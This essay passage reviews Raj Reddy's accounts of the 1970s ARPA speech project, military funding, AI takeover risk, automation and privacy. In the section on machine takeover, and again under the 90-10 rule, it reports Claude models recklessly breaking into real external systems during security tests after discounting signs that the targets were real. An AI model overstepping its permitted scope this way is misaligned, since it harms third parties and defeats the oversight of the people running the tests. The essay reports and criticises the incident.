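Reddy told Markoff in 2018 that "almost everybody did it" and that the groups differed mainly in speed, and he told Hsu much the same three years later. The September 1976 results, which Erman and colleagues reprint, contradict this account. The branching factor in the table roughly measures how many words the grammar allows at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

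| System | Test | Branching factor | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Many speakers | Not set | Under 10% | About 300 |
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | 184 sentences, 5 speakers | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | 22 sentences, 1 speaker | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 124 sentences, 3 speakers | 196 | 56% | 500 |
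| SDC's system | 54 sentences, 1 speaker | 105 | 76% | 92 |

BBN's and SDC's systems misunderstood more than half of their sentences. SRI never got its system fully working on a large vocabulary, and it tested the system with a simulated word recogniser. Hearsay-II met the accuracy target only with the easier grammar. Its 9 per cent error rate came from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third mistake would have put it over the limit. Reddy reported an earlier test with the same grammar, on about 100 sentences, in which the error rate was 16 per cent.

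Erman, Reddy and their co-authors, who had built Hearsay-II, concluded that only Harpy had clearly met the target. Dennis Klatt, an MIT speech scientist who reviewed the project in 1977 for the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*, reached the same conclusion.

However, comparing the results is unfair to BBN and SDC, whose grammars allowed far more words at each point in a sentence. Their systems also had no training sentences from the test speakers, while Harpy and Hearsay-II had 20 from each. Carnegie Mellon had shrewdly chosen a task that met the committee's conditions without being harder than necessary.

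Reddy's recollections of speed are also unreliable. He told Markoff that Carnegie Mellon's systems were 100,000 times faster than slow ones such as BBN's, but by instruction count Harpy was about 18 times faster. He told Hsu that Harpy worked "in real time", then explained that this meant answering within a few seconds. The project's target assumed a computer much faster than Carnegie Mellon's. A PDP-10 executed roughly 0.4 to 2 million instructions a second, depending on the model, so Harpy would have taken between half a minute and three minutes to process a typical test sentence of 2.6 seconds, even with no other programs running. At the time, Reddy wrote that his group's systems usually ran slower than real time. He also mentioned a version of Harpy that ran faster than real time on several tasks, using an experimental computer with many processors, and this may be what he remembers.

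Harpy cost about $5 per sentence, by the same paper's estimate. The system had shown that Pierce was too pessimistic about what a machine could do with a narrow task, but at that price his complaint about economics still applied.

### After 1976

ARPA did not follow the project with another like it. Some histories of AI say that the agency felt cheated by a system that understood words only in a particular order, and cancelled Carnegie Mellon's contract in 1974. The date must be wrong, because work on Hearsay-II continued until the programme ended in 1976. Harpy did have this limitation, since it could recognise only the sentences in its network. But the committee had openly allowed a "highly artificial syntax", so ARPA had little basis for claiming that anyone had misled it.

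Reddy told Hsu that his group "continued on that" after 1976, and moved straight on to ARPA's next programme, on understanding images. When Hsu asked how Carnegie Mellon had survived the "AI funding winters", he said only that he had been in the right place at the right time. He may have felt the loss less than others because Carnegie Mellon also had broad ARPA grants that could support many kinds of research. The field as a whole did have a gap in funding. KubeDojo credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, with restarting funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s, this time organised around shared tests.

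### Computing power against knowledge

The main lesson Reddy draws is that computing power and data work better than hand-written knowledge. He told Markoff that as late as 2000 he would have said machines would not recognise ordinary conversation from any speaker in his lifetime. He credited their success to the growth in computing power, a million-fold by his 2018 figure and a billion-fold by his 2021 figure, and gave no credit to his own field's research. He also told Hsu that statistical language systems made at least 30 per cent fewer errors than the ones his colleagues had built by hand.

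Reddy's best evidence for the weakness of hand-written knowledge is a test in which five phoneticians (specialists in speech sounds) agreed only about 66 per cent of the time. If experts differ on a third of what they hear, a programmer who turns one expert's judgments into rules will often contradict the other four. This is probably the experiment that Reddy and the phonetician Linda Shockey reported in 1974, in which listeners transcribed languages they did not know. If so, it shows how hard it is to identify speech from sound alone, and how much people normally rely on knowing the words. That supports Reddy's case against rules for identifying sounds, but it also supports Pierce's view that a recogniser needs knowledge of the language.

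The speech project fits the lesson badly. On the same task and the same test sentences, Harpy made fewer errors than Hearsay-II with a third of the computing. Erman and colleagues thought Harpy's efficient search let it keep considering doubtful routes for longer. They also credited its better hand-written rules for the joins between words, and extra tuning, which was possible because test runs took little computing. Reddy drew nearly the opposite lesson at the time, presenting speech as one of the few areas of AI in which adding knowledge had made a system both faster and more accurate.

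Sphinx is much better evidence for his later view, though it was not as purely statistical as he sometimes suggests. When Hsu asked whether people had still built its higher levels by hand, Reddy answered "Exactly". Sphinx learned the sounds from data, while its designers supplied the dictionary and the grammar. Lee, Hsiao-Wuen Hon and Reddy reported in 1990 that Sphinx recognised 96 per cent of words on a 997-word task with a restrictive grammar, but only 71 per cent with no grammar. Later systems learned the higher levels from data as well, which did require the enormous growth in computing that Reddy describes.

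## Reddy on military money, the dangers of AI and its future

The Defense Department paid for most of the research Reddy describes, and in April 2021 Hsu asked how he had handled the ethics of this funding. "Delicately," Reddy said, laughing. He added that he had no problem with it personally, because he thought the work was right.

He also says he gave no serious thought to the social effects of his work until the 1990s, but he is being too hard on himself. In the early 1980s he was the unpaid chief scientist of the Centre Mondial in Paris, which tried out computers for schools and village health care and sent some to Senegal. He told Markoff that he joined because he wanted technology to help poor and illiterate people. He was already thinking about who might benefit from computers, though he doesn't describe thinking then about who might suffer.

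### Hinton, Kannan and the DARPA grant

Two of Reddy's colleagues, Geoffrey Hinton and the theorist Ravi Kannan, were much less comfortable with military money. They relied on computers that Carnegie Mellon had bought with a broad DARPA grant held by Reddy or Allen Newell. Neither had to do anything for DARPA in return, but Reddy says the university lost both of them over the funding. He had told them that the funds were "going to be spent somewhere", and that open, fundamental research was a better use of the money than weapons.

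In November 2021 Reddy gave Hsu a different explanation for Hinton's departure. He said that Hinton, being British, had wanted to live elsewhere and to find a place where he could make his ideas work. The April version is more convincing, since Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2023 that he had left because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In November Reddy was responding to a suggestion that Hinton had succeeded by leaving the mainstream, and he was keen to show that Carnegie Mellon had respected him.

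Reddy also pointed out that Kannan had ended up at Microsoft, which he thought had just won a $20 billion military contract for cloud computing. He was probably thinking of the US Army's agreement, two weeks earlier, to buy up to $22 billion worth of headsets for soldiers. The headset contract would have made his point stronger, since a combat headset is closer to the fighting than a data centre. But the example shows only that military money is hard to avoid. Hinton and Kannan could have accepted that and still wanted to take less of it.

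The university's one firm limit was that it would do no classified research and all its work had to be publishable. Companies objected because they wanted to protect trade secrets. The university eventually agreed to delay publication for a year or two and never to publish a company's own data.

Reddy's reply to his colleagues holds only if the money they refused would have gone to weapons. If it might have gone to open research at another university instead, refusing it might have done little harm. A ban on secrecy also doesn't stop anyone from using the results in war. DARPA paid for Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicles through Strategic Computing, a 1980s programme whose goals included an unmanned vehicle for the Army. Reddy's former student Alex Waibel worked on speech translation for troops in the former Yugoslavia.

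Openness did bring civilian benefits. Reddy used a DARPA project on sensor networks to pay Rick Rashid to build an operating system called Mach. Anyone could use the code, and Apple later built the iPhone's software on it.

Reddy argues more candidly that "defense is essential" and deserves support. He was happy to work on software that would let a military factory make tanks one day and Toyotas the next. Someone who accepts that defense deserves support doesn't need to claim to be keeping money away from weapons. This argument would not have satisfied Hinton, who objected to taking part himself, and Reddy admits that colleagues found his reply hard to accept.

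### The case against a machine takeover

Reddy told Hsu that there was "no reason at all" to expect computers to take over the world. Across the three later interviews, his argument goes roughly as follows:

1. All knowledge can do good or harm, and refusing to acquire it does not remove the danger.
2. AI researchers want machines to do particular things that people do. They are not building replacements for people.
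3. An intelligent machine would learn from experience, use large amounts of knowledge, respond in real time, communicate in language, and handle symbols and abstractions. No machine does all five.
4. The real danger therefore comes from people, either a small group with superhuman powers or attackers who shut down power and computer networks.

Reddy got the point about knowledge from Herbert Simon, who told him that "knowledge is better than no knowledge" because Russia or China might otherwise get it first. This may be true, but it applies to all knowledge, whether harmless or dangerous, so it doesn't help us judge how dangerous AI is. It also conflicts with Reddy's advice that young innovators refuse work they know will cause harm. If a rival will do the work anyway, refusing achieves little, which is what Reddy thought about Hinton's refusal.

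Reddy was wrong about researchers' aims. In November 2021 he said that, as far as he knew, nobody was working on AGI. But OpenAI's 2018 charter centered on AGI, which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Reddy also guaranteed that none of the field's founders had said AI would replace human beings. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, although he expected people to keep their jobs. Reddy's own Robotics Institute designed "lights-out" factories with nobody inside.

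The five marks of intelligence fairly summarised what machines lacked in 2021, but they are much less reassuring now. Hinton said in December 2025 that the length of tasks AI can do was doubling about every seven months, according to *The Man Who Built Modern AI Says Your Job May Not Survive It* (Alleyne, 2025). METR, an organisation that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in its November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

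Learning from experience is the most doubtful of the five. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on learning by trial and error, argued in July 2026 that current systems pass on human knowledge and cannot discover their own, according to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言* (2026), a Chinese news report. He went too far, because in October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, which overturned two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science with a proof that an Anthropic model had produced. But a model does not usually keep learning from its own work after its training ends, so Reddy and Sutton are still partly right.

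A machine can do damage without having all five marks. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that everything was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged that the models had discounted signs that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The incidents were nothing like a takeover, but no human attacker had ordered the break-ins. Reddy's account of the danger covers powerful people and hostile hackers, but not accidents of this kind.

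### Hackers, superhumans and chimpanzees

Reddy did describe some serious dangers. He asked Hsu to imagine a technology that could take down the world's internet and power systems at once, and gave "what happened in Iran" as his best example. He probably meant the blackout at the Natanz nuclear site three days earlier, which Iran blamed on Israeli sabotage. He thought AI mainly made such attacks faster, so societies need to be able to recover just as fast.

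Reddy told Markoff that the other danger was the arrival of a new species. This would be a small group of people, perhaps in Silicon Valley, who looked like everyone else but had tools so advanced that their abilities would seem like magic. He hoped antitrust law would restrain them, unless one of them became too powerful for it.

Markoff then asked about the warnings from Hawking, Musk and others that machine intelligence might be hostile. "It could be true in the following sense," Reddy replied. "Am I hostile to chimpanzees?" He said he mostly leaves them alone but might swat one that bothered him, and that somebody might occasionally hunt an animal for pleasure. He concluded that intelligent machines would leave most people in peace.

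The analogy implies much of the danger Markoff was asking about. Chimpanzees are endangered largely because people have hunted them and cleared their forests, and people can clear a forest without being hostile to the animals in it. Their survival now depends on human decisions that they cannot influence. Reddy also compared the superhuman group to *Homo sapiens* and everyone else to Neanderthals, who died out.

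Hinton draws a much darker conclusion from the same kind of comparison. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983...* (Wright, 2026) revisits Hinton's early work after Hinton had resigned from Google and warned about the dangers of AI. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that AI had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of causing human extinction within thirty years, and asked how often a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one. The percentage is his personal judgement, but Reddy has no answer to the question and only expects the stronger side to behave well.

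### AGI, Dreyfus and "understanding"

When Markoff asked in 2018 whether AGI was possible, Reddy said yes, provided that people still handled the hardest part. By November 2021 he was dismissing the idea of AGI, telling Hsu, "Nobody knows what the hell that means." He argued that AGI, unlike a chess game, has no agreed measure of success, so a critic can always find something else that the machine can't do. He added that most people don't have general intelligence by that standard either.

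This is a reasonable complaint about vague goals, but Reddy had just given Hsu a meaningful definition of AGI, though one that may be hard to test. He said AGI would have to meet every requirement on a list he credited to Newell, which adds tolerance of error and ambiguity to the five marks.

Reddy was harsher about the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s onwards. He said that critics like Dreyfus pushed the field in a "completely useless" direction and had never built anything that worked. He preferred Newell's way of settling arguments, in which two people who disagree must find an experiment that would prove one of them wrong. Reddy said Dreyfus had claimed that no chess program would beat him, and that one did ten years later. Dreyfus in fact lost to an MIT program in 1967, two years after belittling chess programs in a paper, and he denied ever saying that a program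 couldn't beat him.

Dreyfus mainly argued that human skill depends on having a body and on background knowledge that nobody can write down as rules. Reddy has come to agree with much of this. He told Markoff that no textbook explains how people recognise speech, and he told Hsu that hand-programming was "doomed to failure" because the world would never have enough programmers. Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based methods that Reddy's generation preferred, but less right about the need for a body, since today's language models get most of their knowledge from text.

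Hsu asked whether philosophers and social scientists had any role, and Reddy said that ethicists "absolutely" did. He compared self-driving cars to the first motor cars, which had accidents before driving licences were introduced. Waiting for accidents before making rules works when a society can survive them and learn from them, but it would be a poor way to prepare for the worldwide loss of power that he fears.

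The two men also discussed what it means for a machine to understand language. Reddy said that Simon used to lecture for an hour on the word "understand". Understanding could mean answering questions, summarising a text, picking out the names in it or explaining a diagram. Simon's test was to answer the questions at the end of a textbook chapter, which had defeated his students. Reddy said in 2021 that this problem was still unsolved. The nearest attempt came from the Allen Institute for AI, whose program scored about 50 per cent on an eighth-grade science exam in 2015. Many of its mistakes came from words with several meanings, such as "bank", and the institute spent four years improving it.

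Hsu then asked about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released the year before. Reddy said it understood nothing, because it was "purely based on statistics" and one extra sentence could ruin a correct answer. The failure with an extra sentence is good evidence, because anyone can check it. The objection to statistics is weaker, because Reddy had just defined understanding by what a system can do, and current models can answer questions on a textbook chapter and summarise it. If using statistics rules out understanding no matter what a model can do, no experiment could settle the matter, and Newell's rule would count against Reddy.

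### The 90-10 rule

Under Reddy's 90-10 rule, machines do 90 per cent of a person's daily work and the person does the rest, becoming ten times as productive. "I can do one day's work in one hour," he told Markoff. He had used a similar idea in the 1970s on a NASA study of robots in space. Because fully self-copying machines were not feasible, the study suggested sending some equipment to the Moon and letting it build most of a factory there.

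The arithmetic leaves out the time people spend checking the machine:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work left to the person + time spent checking)

If people have 10 per cent of the work left to do and don't check the machine's part, the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.1, or ten times. If checking takes another 10 per cent of the original time, the speed-up falls to five times. Under the 80-20 version, the same amount of checking reduces it from five times to about 3.3. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how far people can trust the machine's work.

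Reddy's best story about the rule is about a fully automatic production line that Ford built in the mid-1980s to make fenders for its new Taurus. He half-admits that his institute's advice was behind it. When one part of the line broke, everything stopped, because the designers had left no space for a person to do the machine's job. The car was selling fast, so the factory manager threw out the automation and went back to using people. Markoff had never heard the story, and Reddy gives no source for it, but the engineering lesson is sound. A person can take over from a machine only if the designers have left room for it and the person still knows how to do the work.

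The rule also requires the machine to ask for help at the right moment. Reddy told Markoff that a general intelligence must "know what it does not know" and say so when it is unsure. His first program could not do this when it mistook a whistle for a vowel. People would supply the missing answer, and the machine would store it for next time. The Claude models in Anthropic's tests had signs that the systems they were attacking were real, but they carried on when they should have stopped to ask.

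If the machine does learn from each answer, the human share will keep shrinking. A 90-10 split could become 95-5 and then 99-1. The rule therefore describes a stage in automation and gives no reason to expect that stage to last.

### Half the jobs, or new ones

Reddy saw that his rule could frighten people as much as full automation does. If machines do 90 per cent of the work, he told Markoff, people will ask whether 90 per cent of the jobs will disappear. If productivity rises tenfold, everyone will keep their present hours only if customers want ten times as much.

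In 2018 Reddy thought that half of people would lose the jobs they had, and he called this a much better-founded threat than hostile machines. He had little faith in retraining, and imagined a veteran coal miner who doesn't want to change occupations. He proposed a basic income of $30,000 a year for everyone, including billionaires. For the 327 million people then in the United States, that would have cost about $9.8 trillion a year, more than twice total federal spending.

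Three years later he was much more cheerful. He told Hsu that 95 per cent of people had lived on farms before the Industrial Revolution, that 4 per cent now produced all the food, and that the rest had found other things to do. He expected machines to take over the boring work and people to invent new work, and said there might eventually be "plenty of everything". Gulf Times' *Artificial intelligence in focus at CMU Q lecture* reports that he also said, in an undated lecture in Qatar, that AI would eliminate some jobs but ultimately create more.

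Both answers could be right if the losses come first and the new work later. But Americans left farming slowly. About 40 per cent of American workers were still on farms in 1900, so many families could adjust over generations. Those who left also went to jobs that machines couldn't do. If machines can do most mental work as well, there will be fewer such jobs.

In December 2025, Hinton predicted that AI would gain the ability to replace "many other jobs" in 2026 (Ma, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that the jobs of the future would be radically different. He hoped for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI, an idea close to Reddy's 90-10 rule.

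The evidence from 2026 falls far short of Reddy's figure of half. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, HRD America reported in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. A Statistics Canada study found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and Head Topics noted in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026) that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. If AI caused the American gap, it is hurting new workers before experienced ones like Reddy's veteran miner.

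### A humane society and its price

Reddy's greatest hopes are for people whom computers have left out. He told Hsu that two to three billion people read poorly or not at all, and that most of the internet is useless to anyone who doesn't know English. A phone that could listen, talk and translate would remove both barriers. A villager with perhaps 1,000 products in the local shops could choose from more than a million online, and a Telugu speaker could use the English Wikipedia, which he said had about a hundred times as many articles as the Telugu one. He expected this within five to twenty years, depending on funding. Apple and Google have since put live speech translation on phones, so his forecast was about right for widely spoken languages.

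Reddy wants governments to provide the phones, laptops and connections, as they provide roads. His cost estimates are rough. He told Hsu that $20 billion, or about $60 each, would buy every American a laptop, then raised the budget fivefold, which gives a more plausible $300 each.

Reddy believes that once everyone has a phone, AI could help create a "humane society" that notices when people are in trouble. He told Markoff that if phones showed a crowd queuing for an hour at a well, a computer could infer a water shortage. He thought the same approach could detect hunger, and even slavery, which he said affected 25 million people.

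In November 2021 Reddy gave Hsu the example of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. An ideal system would have warned every fisherman on the south Indian coast, in Tamil, in time to run. He said this would take an AI with "god-like properties", one that knew where everyone was and what language they spoke.

He calls privacy the "big elephant" in this plan. He admits that current methods of anonymizing data are not good enough, but thinks better ones could cut the chance of identifying someone to one in a billion. People would also choose whether to take part, as drivers do when they share their location with the traffic app Waze. Location data will make the one-in-a-billion target very hard to reach. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in *Unique in the Crowd* (2013) that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people in a set of phone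 records.

Reddy also suggested differential privacy, which guarantees that a published result would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Researchers usually achieve this by adding random noise. This method could safely show that about a thousand people were on a beach, but not which phones the system should ring.

The tsunami warning doesn't need that information. A phone network can already send an alert in several languages to every phone within range of a mast, without knowing who owns the phones. The waves took about two hours to reach India, so there was also more time than the 15 minutes Reddy allowed. Slavery is a much harder case because the system would have to pick out one particular person, and someone in bondage may not be free to opt in or even to have a phone.

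Whoever ran such a system would also have much of the power that Reddy fears a few superhuman people would hold. He told Hsu in April that the people who misuse technology are usually "people in power", but he proposed no check on the people who would watch everyone's phones. At the end of the 2018 interview, he told Markoff that he didn't mind whether a humane society was a democracy or a dictatorship, as long as it took care of everyone's problems. A dictatorship that could track every citizen could find its opponents as easily as it could find the hungry.
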